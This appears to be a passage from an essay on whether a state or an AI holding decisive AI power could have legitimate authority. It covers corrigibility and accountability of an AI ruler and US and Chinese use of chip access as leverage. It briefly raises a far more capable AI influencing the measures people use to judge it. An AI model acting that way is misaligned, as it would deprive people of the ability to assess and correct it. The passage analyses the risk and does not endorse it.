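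| Subsidiarity: the ruler acts only where lower levels cannot | Fails because the AI does almost everything better, so its role keeps growing | At risk for the same reason |
| Resilience: the system survives if the ruler fails | Fails because everything depends on one AI | Fails if the world depends on one state's AI |
| Accountability: someone can question and penalize the ruler | Depends on technical progress | Depends on courts, voters and the press at home |
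| Corrigibility: people can correct or remove the ruler | Depends on technical progress | Possible for citizens, but hardly for foreigners |

Rost thinks better design could fix two of the failures. Several AI systems could check each other, which would improve resilience, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's role. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and subjects have roughly similar minds.

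Rost writes about moral legitimacy, so his result does not predict what people would believe. Weber's prophets and war heroes won followers who could not check their claims, and people might likewise revere an AI they could not understand. They might also accept it because of its record. Rost considers this the most promising route but points out that a far more capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge its results.

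A human government has an advantage here because its officials can explain themselves in terms that other people understand. They would lose that advantage if they came to follow AI advice they could not assess. If a foreign minister told other countries to close their factories because the AI had recommended it, the minister could not answer their objections. The state would still formally rule, but its subjects would have the same reasons to object as if the AI ruled them directly.

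### Access to AI as a benefit and as leverage

No state can yet override all others, but the United States and China already use access to AI in their dealings with weaker countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule letting 18 close allies and partners buy advanced AI chips freely. Most other countries, including NATO member Poland, would have faced limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before most of it took effect, and made separate deals. In November 2025 it allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each if they met American security and reporting requirements.

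The United States has used chips as leverage against China since 2022, when it first restricted sales of the most advanced ones, but it has changed the policy often. In April 2025 it blocked the H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in the summer it allowed sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. China discouraged its companies from buying the H20 and promoted domestic chips. Other countries could reasonably conclude that their access to American chips depends on whatever terms the United States is offering at the time.

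China has offered more things that it cannot take back. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many models that anyone can download and run. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, although it may not get the next one. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organization. But China uses leverage too, where it has some. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths that would have required case-by-case approval for uses in advanced chips, then suspended them for a year after a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping.

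Companies can exert similar pressure. Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or regulation. In a similar case in July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court. Segal also warns that if Washington politicizes its relations with AI companies, foreign partners may stop trusting American technology and adopt less of it.

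Whether conditional access is a benefit or a threat depends on the starting point, as it does with trade preferences. A first offer of chips makes a country better off. Once its hospitals, banks and ministries rely on them, a threat to switch them off is close to coercion. Neither the offer nor the threat gives the supplier authority. A supplier might gain some if it kept its commitments for years, applied the same terms to friends and critics, and gave customers a way to leave. The United States has started poorly by changing its policy often, and China's more generous offers are too recent to show how it would behave if it were far ahead.

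### What each explanation predicts

If states comply mainly from fear, a state with a decisive AI advantage should get nearly complete obedience wherever it can watch and punish. Consulting other governments or keeping its promises would make little difference to how much they obey. Disobedience should appear where surveillance is weak and spread quickly if the AI fails.

If states comply because they benefit, their behavior should depend on what the dominant state offers and what else is available. They would build their own AI or turn to another supplier whenever the terms became bad enough. Once no alternative remained, the dominant state could keep worsening the terms until its rule was hard to distinguish from coercion.

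If belief in legitimacy matters, we would expect other governments to treat two dominant states with equally powerful AI differently. They would give honest warnings and undemanded help to the one that accepted binding limits early, kept its commitments and gave reasons others could assess. They would also resist orders that broke that state's own rules, even if resisting harmed them somewhat. If governments are mostly pretending to accept the state's authority, we would expect public praise to increase as surveillance improves, and officials' private opinions to become harder to discover.

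A decisive AI advantage would make these predictions harder to test. The best test of whether a state believes an authority is legitimate is whether it follows the authority's rules when it could break them in secret, and good enough surveillance would make that impossible. The dominant state could then see that everyone obeyed, but not why. To find out, it would have to stop watching for a while or let a country leave without punishment, and either would mean giving up some of the control that made legitimacy seem unnecessary.
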